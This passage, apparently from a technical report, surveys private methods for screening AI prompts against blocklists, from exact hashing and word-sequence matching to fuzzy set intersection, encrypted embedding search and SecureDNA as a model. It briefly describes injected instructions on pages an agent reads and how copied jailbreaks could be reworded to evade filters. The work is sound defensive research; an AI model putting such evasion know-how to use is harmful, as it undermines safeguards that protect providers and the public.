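An AI agent that uses tools also reads text that was not in the prompt the user sent. The prompt might say only "follow the instructions on this page". Checking the page in advance is not enough, because its owner can change it afterwards. Thomas and colleagues also note that malicious sites often show harmless content to security scanners and something else to real visitors. The system therefore has to check each tool result when it reaches the model.

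If the tool runs on the provider's side, the user's software never receives the result, so it can't prove anything about it. If the tool runs on the user's computer, the user can replace the result with other text. A system called DECO, which Grubbs and colleagues discuss, lets a user prove that a response came from a particular website, but it needs a third party to take part in the connection. The proofs would also slow the agent down, taking more than ten minutes for 100 tool results of 2,000 bytes each at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured. Checking everything in one attested program avoids these proofs, as long as all text entering the model passes through that program.

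### When the user controls the model

All these methods require a person or system other than the user that can block an unchecked prompt. The middlebox can block the connection, the provider can withhold the answer, and the program in protected hardware can deny access to the model. When the model runs on the user's own laptop, nobody else can block the prompt. A zero-knowledge proof would not stop the user from deleting the check, because the model can answer without anyone seeing the proof.

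Thomas and colleagues suggest that future messages might carry proof of passing a blocklist check. That could work for messaging, because the recipient's phone could reject a message without proof. A prompt to a local model has no outside recipient to check for it. A manufacturer could restrict a device to approved software, but a determined user could run a freely available model on another machine.

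## What exact matching catches and misses in written prompts

Even if the model answers exactly the text that was checked, the check can only find text that is on the list. All the protocols described so far test for equality, and two texts have the same cryptographic hash only if every character is the same. A list that contains "Can you suggest a good bakery near the station?" won't match "Which bakery by the station would you recommend?", even though the two questions mean the same thing.

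Exact matching also misses reworded questions when AI companies store and reuse answers to save money. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) gives the example of "What's the weather in India" and "India weather forecast", which an exact lookup treats as two different questions. In a test with 500 prompts, *SemanticALLI* (2026) found no exact repeats, although 194 of the prompts were close enough in meaning to an earlier one to reuse its answer. Live traffic may contain more repeats than this test set.

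### Stretching equality

The simplest remedy is to tidy the text before hashing it. The software converts every letter to lower case, reduces each run of spaces to one and removes punctuation, so that "Hello!" and "hello" have the same hash. This does not help with the two bakery questions. Tidying needs no extra lookups and causes few false positives, although "US" and "us" become the same word. The user and the list holder must follow the same rules, including those for accented letters, or even an exact copy may not match.

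Hashing overlapping sequences of words can find a passage that someone has edited or placed inside a longer text. Take this 20-word sentence from a cake recipe:

*Preheat the oven to 180 degrees, butter a round tin, and line the base with a sheet of baking paper.*

The sentence has 16 five-word sequences, starting with "preheat the oven to 180" and "the oven to 180 degrees". Suppose the list contains the hashes of all 16, and a user replaces "butter" with "grease" and "sheet" with "piece", changing one word in ten. Five of the sequences contain "butter" and four others contain "sheet", so seven still match. A hash of the whole sentence would not match.

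The table shows how the result depends on sequence length. The last column is for a long text in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being different, so a sequence of n words is unchanged with probability 0.9ⁿ.

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the recipe sentence | Sequences that still match | Share that survives in a long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 18 | 12 | 73% |
| 5 words | 16 | 7 | 59% |
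| 8 words | 13 | 2 | 43% |
| 20 words | 1 | 0 | 12% |

Short sequences catch more edited copies, but they also turn up in harmless text. Many recipes, for example, contain "line the base with a". The list holder can delete sequences that are common in ordinary writing, but some coincidental matches will remain. If the list matches one harmless prompt in a million, a service that receives a billion prompts a day will have about 1,000 false positives daily.

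A system could instead act only when much of the text matches. Researchers do this to remove near-duplicates from collections of prompts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes a filter that uses five-word sequences and a similarity threshold of 70%. The two recipe sentences share seven of their 25 distinct five-word sequences, or 28%, so a filter of this kind would treat them as different texts. A rule that needs several matches is also harder to apply privately, because a plain membership test reveals each match separately. The system would need to hide the matches until there were enough of them, as Apple's design did with secret sharing.

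Matching word sequences requires almost one lookup per word of the prompt and also makes the list much longer. Ten thousand listed passages of 500 words each become almost five million entries, which would take up nearly 500 megabytes in the scrambled format that Thomas and colleagues use.

The list holder can also add known variants of each entry. This works well for a text that circulates in a dozen versions, but rewording in general produces far too many versions to list. If each of the 20 words in the recipe sentence had two acceptable substitutes, there would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions of the sentence. Changes in word order would add many more.

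### Strings that have to be exact

Some content recurs in identical form because it stops working if anyone changes it. A victim's payment won't reach a scammer's cryptocurrency wallet if one character of the address is wrong. A web address leads to one particular page. Security companies already exchange lists of phishing addresses and hashes of malicious files.

An AI provider could use blocklists to check files that users attach and pages that an agent is about to open. Software can recognise a web or wallet address by its format, so a prompt with two links needs only two lookups. The main weakness is the delay before a new phishing site is added to the list.

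A match doesn't show what the user wants. Someone who pastes in a suspicious email and asks whether it is a scam sends the same wallet address as the scammer would. Displaying a warning in this case is harmless and may help, but a system that reports users or closes their accounts could punish the victim.

Many people paste in prompt templates, such as jailbreaks from online forums, without changing them, then add a request of their own. The hash of the whole prompt therefore won't match the hash of the template, so the software has to look for word sequences from the template instead.

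Other requests have no fixed text to match. A person who wants help with a fraud can describe it in their own words, perhaps over several turns, and no list will contain that description.

### How often real prompts repeat

Two public collections of conversations give some idea of how much text recurs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from about 210,000 users of a free online service in 2023. The public version of WildChat-4.8M contains 3.2 million conversations between OpenAI's models and people who received free access in return for sharing their data. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) describes filtering repeats out of LMSYS-Chat-1M to obtain natural conversations, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes doing the same with WildChat-4.8M.

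| Collection | Conversations before filtering | What the filter removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English only | 777,000 | First messages that appeared more than three times, and common templates | 62% |
| WildChat-4.8M, all languages | 3,199,860 | Exact copies of another conversation | 10% |
| WildChat-4.8M, English only, after removing copies | 1,016,665 | Conversations with frequently repeated seven-word sequences | 76% |

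The WildChat figures suggest that matching word sequences finds far more repetition than hashing whole texts. But much of this repetition comes from software. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces huge spikes in WildChat's traffic to automated prompts that reuse identical templates for tasks such as translation. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports one template that appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations.

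People repeat themselves and one another too, though probably much less. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found high rates of both identical and similar prompts within each month on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare AI models. But in *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025), a system could reuse a stored answer to a similar prompt 55% of the time for code generation and only 12% for chat, 10% for legal questions and 6% for medical ones. Exact matching would find fewer repeats, because these figures include prompts that are similar but not identical.

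A list of popular jailbreak templates would catch some jailbreaks. The best evidence on misuse comes from *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection. Many of the jailbreaks in it were exact copies of prompts circulating online, and 56 users sent one of them a total of 408 times. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that jailbreaks were common among the longest prompts in a later version of WildChat, and removed some of them by searching for known opening words.

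Nobody appears to have measured what share of all harmful prompts are copies of earlier ones. The public version of WildChat-4.8M is poorly suited to measuring this because it leaves out 1.54 million conversations classed as toxic. A provider could measure it from its own records by hashing the prompts its classifiers flag and counting how many had already appeared a week or a month earlier. The delay matters because a list can't catch a repeat that arrives before an analyst has added the original.

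### How SecureDNA makes exact matching work

SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, faces a problem similar to rewording in prompts. *clarifying dna screening* describes a virus whose genome has 11,604 letters. If someone ordered a copy with one unimportant letter changed, comparing the whole sequence would find no match.

Most screening tools deal with this by looking for similar sequences. According to Baum and colleagues, similarity search raises false alarms that experts have to review, and more of them as the pieces get shorter. SecureDNA's designers wanted a clear answer that machines, including the benchtop devices that print DNA in laboratories, could act on without an expert. They kept exact matching and concentrated on building the list.

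Each hazardous sequence is first cut into overlapping windows of a fixed length, such as letters 1 to 42, then 2 to 43. The windows are 30 or 42 letters of DNA, or 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A 1,000-letter order has 971 windows of 30 letters, and one changed letter affects at most 30 of them. DNA encodes proteins in units of three letters, and several units can stand for the same amino acid. Translating the sequence into amino acids is therefore similar to tidying text, because it removes differences in spelling that don't affect the protein.

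Next, for some of the windows, software predicts which changes would leave the biological function at least partly intact. The designers add up to 10 million of these variants to the list. They choose the variants partly at random, which the MIT Media Lab says keeps an attacker from knowing how many changes would be needed.

Finally, they remove every window that also occurs in harmless DNA. If β is the set of hazardous windows, β′ the set of variants and α the set of windows found in harmless sequences, the list contains everything in β or β′ that is not in α, written (β ∪ β′) \ α.

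The Secure DNA Project, as it was first called, tested the idea on M13, a virus that infects bacteria. The researchers built lists to protect nine windows of its proteins. They made about 21,000 attempts to get past the list at each window, using variants with up to six changed amino acids, and measured how well the altered viruses worked. The windows where the lists reliably blocked these attempts had features in common, which the researchers used to choose windows in regulated pathogens.

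### Splitting the key between servers

In the example with arithmetic modulo 23, a single list holder used the key 5 to turn the user's blinded number 12 into 18. The same example can show how any three of SecureDNA's five key servers jointly compute an OPRF.

1. The key is now hidden in the curve 5 + 2x + x², calculated modulo 11. The first three servers receive its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 2 and 9.
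2. Each server raises 12 to the power of its share. The results are 12⁸ = 8, 12² = 6 and 12⁹ = 4.
3. The DNA manufacturer's software combines them as 8³ × 6⁸ × 4¹, which is 18.

The exponents 3, 8 and 1 are public and depend only on which servers answered. The result is the same as before, but no server has used or learned the key. SecureDNA also changes the key every one to two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three servers within that time.

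### What SecureDNA achieves

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on real orders from the US, Europe and China, covering more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA. The system would have recommended refusing 0.27% of them. Thirty orders, about one in 5,000, were false alarms, all from virus strains missing from GenBank, the public database of genetic sequences. The system missed none of the controlled sequences in the test.

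The 30 errors on unfamiliar sequences are a better guide to how the system handles new orders than the lack of false alarms on known ones, because the designers had used GenBank to decide which windows to remove. The absence of misses is encouraging, but the test used ordinary commercial orders, not sequences redesigned to avoid detection.

In one demonstration, the system checked 40 million letters in under ten minutes, which cost the customer 61 cents. The current hardware can screen more than four trillion letters a year. A billion 500-word prompts a day would contain about 500 billion word sequences, so a system with the same capacity would use up its yearly total in eight days.

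Some researchers need listed DNA for legitimate work, such as developing a vaccine. A biosafety officer can issue them an exemption token, which makes the database ignore matches with the organisms they have permission to study. An AI provider could issue similar tokens to security researchers who test models with known jailbreaks.

The database also records which listed fragments each manufacturer has received orders for, without receiving the customers' identities. If enough manufacturers took part, these records could show that someone was collecting the pieces of one hazard from several of them. A prompt-screening system could keep similar records to link parts of a listed document that appear in separate prompts, but only if each part was long enough to match on its own.

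### Why language is harder

DNA has only four letters and proteins only 20 amino acids, but that still allows far too many variants to list, so small alphabets alone don't explain why the method works. A window of 20 amino acids has almost 1.9 trillion variants with up to six changes. If SecureDNA used all 10 million of its variants on that one window, it would cover about one in 186,000 of them.

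The list can work because most of those variants are useless to an attacker. A protein has to fold into a stable shape and fit the molecules it acts on, and most changes interfere with this. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian et al., 2026) notes that fewer than one sequence in 10¹¹ may work even for a simple task such as binding to another molecule. These physical limits also help software predict which variants will work.

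A request can be reworded without such limits. Nearly every version of the recipe sentence with sensible substitutes still tells the reader to line a cake tin, and an AI model will understand all of these versions. A list holder could use a language model to generate a million likely versions, but they would cover a tiny fraction of the possibilities. There is also no experiment like the one with M13 to identify which parts of a request can't change.

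Exact matching can also miss context. The same words can appear in a request to write a scam message or in a request to explain why the message is a scam, and a window of eight words is often too short to show which. This is less of a problem in DNA screening, because a stretch of DNA from a dangerous virus has the same biological effect whoever orders it, and a token can show that the customer has permission.

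The list holder could remove from the blocklist any word sequences that also appear in a large collection of ordinary text, much as SecureDNA uses GenBank. This would prevent many false positives but not all, because people write new harmless sentences every day that no collection contains.

Exact matching works best on copied passages. A 20-word sequence from an unpublished paper on viruses is very unlikely to appear in an unrelated prompt by chance, so a match would be strong evidence that the user has the paper or a quotation from it. But if the user asks about the same experiment in their own words, exact matching will miss the prompt.

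Screening DNA is becoming more like screening language. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Microsoft researchers used AI to "paraphrase" proteins, giving them new sequences that might keep the original function. Existing tools could not reliably detect the new sequences until their developers improved them. In a follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four improved tools on fragments of redesigned proteins. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters without further changes, and the other two did better after an upgrade.

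Abel and colleagues, who include a member of the SecureDNA team, want screening to add models that predict what a sequence does, regardless of whether it resembles a listed one. Baum and colleagues expect protein design to gradually make their system less effective. For prompts, the equivalent is to use a classifier alongside the list.

### Who could compile a list of prompts

AI providers are in the best position to collect harmful prompts, because their classifiers flag new ones every day. But each provider sees only its own traffic, and a jailbreak that appears on one service will probably be tried on others. OpenAI publishes threat intelligence reports. It also names two industry groups among its partners, the Frontier Model Forum, which works on AI safety, and the Tech Coalition, which works against online child sexual abuse, but its safety overview does not mention a shared list of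 prompts.

Groups like these could maintain a blocklist, much as the Internet Watch Foundation maintains a list of images. Security companies could contribute malicious files and addresses, and government laboratories could contribute passages from sensitive research. Providers could also use private set intersection to identify flagged texts that several of them had received, without showing one another the rest.

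Privacy promises limit what providers can contribute to a blocklist. A company that deletes prompts after answering them can't analyse them later, so new entries would have to come from flagged prompts that it keeps under exceptions to its deletion policy. Those prompts may contain a customer's confidential documents or the name of someone the user wanted to harm. An analyst would have to remove such details and keep only the part likely to recur.

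The finished list would be dangerous to publish in readable form. A well-chosen technical question can help someone who would not have known what to ask, and a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model. The list would also show which subjects its compilers had overlooked. Publishing only the hashes would not fully protect it, because outsiders could still hash their own guesses and look for matches.

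Biologists have the same problem with data showing which changes to a toxin leave it working. Abel and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which a few secure institutions work with the data, trusted companies receive only the finished screening models, and everyone else submits sequences for checking. A prompt list could have similar tiers, with one institution holding the readable text and the providers holding keyed hashes.

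The Secure DNA Project also planned to include decoys, sequences that look threatening but aren't, so that an attacker would learn little from a match. Decoys would work for prompts too, if honest users seldom sent them.

Much of the blocklist's content, including phishing addresses and widely copied jailbreaks, would already be public, as with SecureDNA's list. The case for secrecy is strongest for unpublished technical material. Nobody has published figures on how often such material turns up in prompts.

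## Matching by similarity instead of equality

A similarity test could match the two bakery questions that exact matching treats as unrelated. The software turns each text into a fingerprint that changes only a little when the text changes a little. A prompt matches if its fingerprint is within a chosen distance d of a listed one. Setting d to zero gives exact matching.

Matching by similarity would catch some of the reworded prompts that a list of exact texts misses. Doing it privately takes much more computation, because the two sides have to measure the distance between their fingerprints without showing them to each other.

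### Measuring distance

For fingerprints made of bits, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions where two strings differ. For example, 10110010 and 10011010 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their distance is 2.

Image matching often looks for similar perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints designed to be similar for images that look alike. Meta's PDQ hash has 256 bits, and a resized copy of a photo usually differs from the original in only a few of them. Apple's 2021 design used a perceptual hash meant to give similar images exactly the same value, so it didn't need to measure the distance between hashes.

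The usual measure for embeddings is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as vectors. To compare (3, 4) and (4, 3), the software multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds the results, which gives 12 + 12 = 24. It then divides by the length of each vector, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for both, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, such as the 1,536 that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces for each text.

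### Sorting similar texts into buckets

Locality-sensitive hashing gives similar items the same hash more often than dissimilar ones. A simple version for embeddings picks a random plane through the origin and writes 1 if the embedding is on one side and 0 if it is on the other. Two embeddings θ degrees apart get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/180.

Sixteen random planes give a 16-bit bucket number, and two texts share a bucket only if all 16 bits agree. Similar texts often differ in at least one bit, so the software can repeat the process with 20 different sets of planes and look for at least one shared bucket.

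| Cosine similarity | Angle | One bit agrees | All 16 bits agree | At least one shared bucket in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 86% | 8.4% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 80% | 2.6% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 67% | 0.15% | 3% |
| 0 | 90° | 50% | 0.0015% | 0.03% |

Comparing bucket numbers requires only exact matching, so 20 ordinary membership tests could do it privately. But on a list of a million entries, even an unrelated prompt would share a bucket with about 300 of them. Buckets can narrow the search, but a second step has to measure the distance between the prompt and the remaining entries.

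The same random planes can also turn an embedding into a longer string for that second step. With 256 planes, two texts with a similarity of 0.9 differ in about 37 bits on average, and two with a similarity of 0 differ in about 128. Protocols designed to compare image hashes can therefore compare texts too.

### Comparing hidden hashes

A list holder who receives a bare perceptual hash can try to guess the content behind it, just as with an ordinary hash (Hua, Namavari and colleagues, 2021, *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing*).

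*Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) proposes protocols that avoid this. In the approximate version, the list holder divides its hashes into buckets, and the user's software computes a bucket number from the user's hash. The software then uses private information retrieval to select that bucket without revealing which one it is. Finally, the two sides privately test whether any hash in the bucket is within the allowed Hamming distance of the user's hash.

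Kulshrestha and Mayer called their protocols practical for mobile devices. Hua and colleagues disagreed, noting that a check against about a million hashes took 27.5 seconds, after 37 seconds of setup, with both sides running on the same workstation. The protocol also missed almost 17% of slightly altered images on average. A 27-second delay might be tolerable for a photo backup, but few people would wait that long for a chatbot to start answering.

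Hua and colleagues made the check faster by revealing a little about the image to the list holder. The user's software picks some of the 256 bits of the image's hash at random, flips each one with a small probability, and sends the result. The list holder returns every listed hash that roughly agrees with those bits, and the software does the final comparison. In tests on social media images, the list holder returned 9.3% of the list on average, which included the hashes of similar images at least 95% of the time. A check against 8.4 million hashes took less than half a second.

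Because of the noise, a list holder that guessed a user had a particular image would be wrong more than half the time. However, this result is for a single check on one set of data. A long conversation about one subject would produce many related checks, which the list holder could combine.

### Fuzzy private set intersection

Fuzzy private set intersection (fuzzy PSI) finds the items in one private set that are close to an item in another. *Fuzzy Private Set Intersection with Large Hyperballs* (van Baarsen and Pu, 2024) does this by extending Apple's protocol.

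Suppose each fingerprint is a pair of whole numbers, and two fingerprints match if they differ by at most 1 in each position. The list contains (4, 7). As in the earlier examples, all arithmetic is modulo 23, the list holder's secret key is 5, and its public reference pair is 8 and 8⁵ = 16.

1. The list holder builds one table for the first number, covering 3, 4 and 5, and another for the second, covering 6, 7 and 8. For each of these values, the table gives the value's hash raised to the secret key. For any other value it gives a random number, and the user can't tell the difference.
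2. The user's fingerprint is (5, 6). The hashes of 5 and 6 are 3 and 2. Looking up 5 in the first table gives 3⁵ = 13, and looking up 6 in the second gives 2⁵ = 9.
3. The user multiplies the two hashes, 3 × 2 = 6, and the two table entries, 13 × 9 = 117, or 2 modulo 23.
4. The user picks two random exponents, 6 and 3, and computes 6⁶ × 8³ = 3 and 2⁶ × 16³ = 13. The user sends 3 and 13 to the list holder.
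5. The list holder raises 3 to its secret key and gets 13, the same as the second number, so the fingerprints match.

If the user's fingerprint were (5, 9), the second number would be too far from 7. Suppose the hash of 9 is 12 and the table returns a random 4. The user would then send 13 and 1, but 13⁵ is 4, not 1, so there is no match. The list holder can't tell which of the two numbers was out of range, or by how much.

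A version for ordinary straight-line distance also requires the user to send one value for every possible squared distance up to the limit, so a limit of 100 would require about 10,000 values.

*Assumption-Free Fuzzy PSI via Predicate Encryption*, by Blass and Noubir, uses a different method for Hamming distance. It replaces every 0 with −1, multiplies the two strings position by position, and sums the products. Each matching position adds 1 to the sum, and each differing position subtracts 1. The two eight-bit strings above give 6 − 2 = 4, so their distance is (8 − 4)/2 = 2.

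The user encrypts the string so that a key made from a listed string can decrypt it only if this sum has a particular value. The list holder tries one key for each allowed distance. If a key works, the list holder learns the user's string and its exact distance from the listed one.

### Why cost grows with distance and dimension

Listing every fingerprint within the allowed distance would make an exact test sufficient, but the list becomes impractically long as the distance grows. A 256-bit hash has 256 neighbours at distance 1, 32,640 at distance 2 and about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ at distance 10.

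Fuzzy PSI avoids most, but not all, of this growth. In van Baarsen and Pu's method, each table covers 2δ + 1 values, where δ is the largest allowed difference. If δ is 10 and an embedding has 1,536 numbers, each listed prompt needs 21 × 1,536 = 32,256 table entries. At 32 bytes each, that is about a megabyte per prompt, or a terabyte for a list of a million prompts.

That still leaves the problem of deciding which listed items to compare with the prompt. Many protocols divide the space into a grid. A listed item's neighbourhood can overlap 4 grid cells in two dimensions, 32 in five, and 2ᵈ in d dimensions. For 1,536 dimensions, this number has 463 digits.

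*Structure-Aware Private Set Intersection, With Applications to Fuzzy Matching* (Garimella, Rosulek and Singh) reduced the communication by sending a compact description of each neighbourhood instead of all its points. But the party with the neighbourhoods still has to compute on every point inside them. With δ = 10, that is about 4 million points per item in five dimensions and 17 trillion in ten.

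Some protocols avoid exponential growth by assuming that listed items are far apart. The strictest assumption is that no two neighbourhoods overlap in any dimension. If each number in an embedding has 256 possible values and δ is 10, each neighbourhood takes up 21 of them, so the list can have at most 12 items. Van Baarsen and Pu need only one dimension in which each neighbourhood is separate from all the others. Even then, 1,536 dimensions allow at most 12 × 1,536 = 18,432 items. A list that includes several versions of the same jailbreak would probably violate the assumption at a much smaller size.

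Measured results reflect these limits. Van Baarsen and Pu needed 432 seconds and 1.2 gigabytes to compare thousands of neighbourhoods with millions of points in five dimensions. In *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report running up to 145 times faster than a later protocol by van Baarsen and Pu. But their "high-dimensional" tests have only 16 to 64 dimensions and rely on the strictest assumption.

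Blass and Noubir make no assumptions about the list, but the list holder has to compare every pair of items. Comparing 1,024 strings with 1,024 others took about 90 minutes for 16-bit strings and a threshold of 8. Doubling either the length or the threshold roughly doubled the time. Checking one prompt against a million entries takes about the same number of comparisons. At 256 bits and a threshold of 50, that check would take about six days on their machine if the time kept growing at that rate.

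### Searching a list of embeddings

Private nearest-neighbour search handles long embeddings much better. The server computes similarity scores that only the user can decrypt, instead of testing whether two items are within a fixed distance.

The user encrypts each number in the embedding, and the server multiplies it by the corresponding number in an embedding on the blocklist and adds up the results. The server never has to multiply two encrypted numbers, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

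To reduce communication, the server can sort its embeddings into groups. Suppose there are two groups of two-number embeddings and the user's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). To search the second group, the user sends an encryption of (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). The zeros cancel the first group, and a listed embedding of (0.8, 0.6) in the second group gives a dot product of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The encryption hides from the server which group the user searched.

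*Amora* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this approach has developed. Tiptoe, an earlier system, searches the group of embeddings whose centre is closest to the user's embedding. Apple's Wally improves on Tiptoe by processing anonymous queries in batches, but it gives a weaker, statistical form of privacy. Both can miss a close match in another group. Pacmann instead links each embedding to its neighbours, and the user's software follows the links towards the closest match. However, it retrieves only one embedding per request.

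Amora combines the two methods by following links between neighbours and retrieving the scores for a whole group at once. On 769,000 news embeddings with 1,024 dimensions, it needed 0.89 megabytes and 0.24 seconds per search, compared with 83 megabytes and 0.54 seconds for Pacmann. Amora found about 94% of the ten closest embeddings.

The table compares these results with the protocols above.

| System | Fingerprint | Items compared | Measured cost | List hidden from user |
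|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulshrestha and Mayer | 256 bits | 1 with 1 million | 27.5 seconds | Optional |
| Hua and colleagues, fastest version | 256 bits | 1 with 8.4 million | Under 0.5 seconds | No |
| van Baarsen and Pu | 5 numbers | Thousands with millions | 432 seconds, 1.2 GB | Yes |
| Blass and Noubir | 16 bits | 1,024 with 1,024 | 90 minutes, 128 MB | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,024 numbers | 1 with 769,000 | 0.24 seconds, 0.89 MB | No |
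| Wang and colleagues | 768 numbers | 1 with 8.8 million | 1.8 seconds, 7.5 MB | No |

Screening a billion prompts a day against a list like the one with news embeddings would require about 1,050 of their eight-core test machines and transfer 890 terabytes a day. At the prices assumed earlier, this would cost at most about $55,000 a day, compared with $3 for exact matching with an OPRF. That is about a twentieth of the assumed cost of answering the prompts.

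The main drawback is that the design does not keep the list secret. A user who sends an encryption of (1, 0, 0, …) learns the first number of every embedding in the group. Repeating this for all 1,024 positions reveals the whole group. A list of 769,000 embeddings has only about 27 groups, so fewer than 28,000 searches would copy the entire list. Wang and colleagues assume a public database, so their design does not need to prevent this, but it cannot be used unchanged for a secret blocklist.

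To keep the list secret, the system must reveal only whether a score is above the threshold. Addition and multiplication are easy under homomorphic encryption, but comparing two numbers is much harder. Panther, which Wang and colleagues mention, protects both the query and the list by combining encryption with a separate protocol for the comparisons.

Newer systems make different trade-offs. *Holo-NN* (Gipson, 2026) reduces encrypted search to a single matrix multiplication, relying on only a few listed items being close to any query. *Privacy-Preserving Product-Quantized Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Framework for Large-scale Datasets* (2026) describes a system that splits the work between homomorphic encryption and protected hardware and handles more than 50 queries a second.

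*Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (Isozaki, Bratina and Kim, 2026) describes a search over a billion embeddings in which the query is encrypted but the server can see which parts of the list it reads. An observer could recover 72% of the links between neighbouring regions of the list from the pattern of reads alone. Adding a fixed set of dummy reads reduced that share to about 2%.

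### Why sending an embedding is not private

It would be much simpler for the user to send the embedding itself, but attackers can often recover the original text from an embedding, even though many texts could in principle produce similar ones.

One method, vec2text, uses two trained models. The first guesses a text from the embedding. The software then computes the embedding of that guess, and the second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve the guess. The software can repeat this correction several times. In its strongest reported result, from 2023, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly (a token is a word or part of a word).

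Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested the method on newer embedding models with texts of 60 to 80 characters. They allowed up to five rounds of correction and ignored capitalization.

| Embedding model | Health-related instructions recovered | General instructions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
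| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health-related texts may have been easier to recover because many follow the same pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...". A long contract would be much harder to recover word for word. But even the failed attempts on ordinary prose were usually close to the original in meaning, which may be enough to expose a medical condition or a planned merger.

Attackers also need less preparation than they once did. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, an attack that needs no training on leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. It generates candidate sentences with a language model and scores them with the victim's embedding model.

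Adding random noise to the embedding makes the text harder to recover, but *TextCrafter* (2025) treats privacy and usefulness as conflicting goals. The conflict is especially direct for a blocklist, because noise that hides the text also moves the embedding closer to some listed prompts and further from others.

The same attacks threaten the list. If the list holder published the embeddings of secret passages about viruses, outsiders could try to reconstruct the passages. A keyed hash does not have this problem, because it keeps no information about which texts are similar.

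### Close in meaning but different in purpose

A second problem is that a text can be close to a harmful prompt without being harmful. Better cryptography would not solve this, though it could make all these protocols faster and hide both the prompt and the list. The examples below use minor mischief in place of real harm.

| Listed prompt | Similar words, opposite purpose | Different words, same purpose |
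|---|---|---|
| How can I sneak a dog into a no-pets flat? | How can I stop a tenant sneaking a dog into a no-pets flat? | My landlord bans animals. What's the best way to keep my spaniel from being noticed? |
| Write an excuse for missing football practice that my coach will believe. | How can a coach tell whether an excuse for missing football practice is true? | Skipped training again. I need a text to Dave that sounds convincing. |
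| How do I peek at my birthday presents without anyone noticing? | How do I stop my children peeking at their birthday presents? | Can you open taped wrapping paper and close it again without leaving marks? |

A crude embedding counts how often each word appears. With this method, the listed question about the dog has a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the landlord's question and 0 to the tenant's reworded one, which shares no words with it.

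A trained embedding would do much better with the reworded question, because it would place "spaniel" near "dog" and "animals" near "pets". But it would also place the landlord's question close to the listed one, since both are about hidden dogs in rented flats. If the landlord's question is closer to the listed one than the reworded question is, any threshold that catches the reworded question will also flag the landlord's.

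The question about wrapping paper could come from an impatient child or from a parent who forgot to put in a card. As with exact matching, the text alone doesn't show which.

Research on private search does not settle how often this happens with real prompts. Wang and colleagues, for example, measure accuracy by how many of the closest embeddings a search finds, but a search could find all of them and still flag mostly harmless prompts. A provider could find out by running a similarity filter and a trained classifier on the same labelled prompts, including many about preventing harm, and comparing how many harmless prompts each wrongly flags when both catch the same share of harmful ones.

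The list holder could reduce the errors by adding harmless examples to the list and flagging a prompt only if its nearest neighbour is a harmful one. The landlord's question would then be closest to other questions about enforcing a lease. But a system that compares a prompt with labelled examples of both kinds is a simple classifier, and it would need many more examples than a blocklist of known prompts does.

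Similarity matching makes some evasion harder, because adding a comma or replacing a few words would no longer get a copied jailbreak past the list. But if the user's software computes the embedding, the user can run the embedding model on other texts too. Someone who knows a listed jailbreak can then keep rewriting it until its similarity to the original is low, without querying the list holder.

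### What the provider can learn within the radius

With exact matching, the provider promises to learn nothing about prompts that are not on the list, but with similarity matching it can promise this only for prompts beyond a certain distance from every listed one. The landlord's question is not on the list, but it may be within that distance, in which case the provider would learn about it.

Protocols differ in how much they reveal. Blass and Noubir's protocol reveals the matching item and its distance, while the basic version of van Baarsen and Pu's protocol reveals only how many of the user's items matched. Even that count can be revealing if the list covers a single subject.

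Exact matching would be almost useless to a list holder who wanted to know which users were asking about divorce, because people phrase the question in many ways. With similarity matching, a few listed questions could cover the whole subject. The list holder could also match more prompts by increasing the radius, without adding anything to the list. At the largest possible radius, every prompt would match, and the protocol's security proof would still hold, because it guarantees only that the protocol reveals nothing beyond the agreed result.

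Teague and Cohney (2024), in *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications*, point out that when private set intersection is used for image matching, it has very strong security guarantees, but the data that goes into it does not. They also note that proposals to open blocklists to inspection work only if people know what to look for, and that it is hard to prove that a list contains nothing close to a given item. A user could therefore have proof that a question is not on the list and still not know whether asking it would cause a match.

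## Running a misuse classifier on hidden prompts

A trained classifier is more likely than a similarity filter to distinguish the landlord's question from the tenant's. To use one privately, the provider would give the imaginary notary a trained model instead of a list, and the notary would announce the model's output for the user's prompt. Cryptographers showed in the 1980s that two parties can do without the notary for any function a computer can calculate, including both list membership and a misuse classifier. When the function itself also has to stay secret, as a provider's classifier might, cryptographers call the technique private function evaluation.

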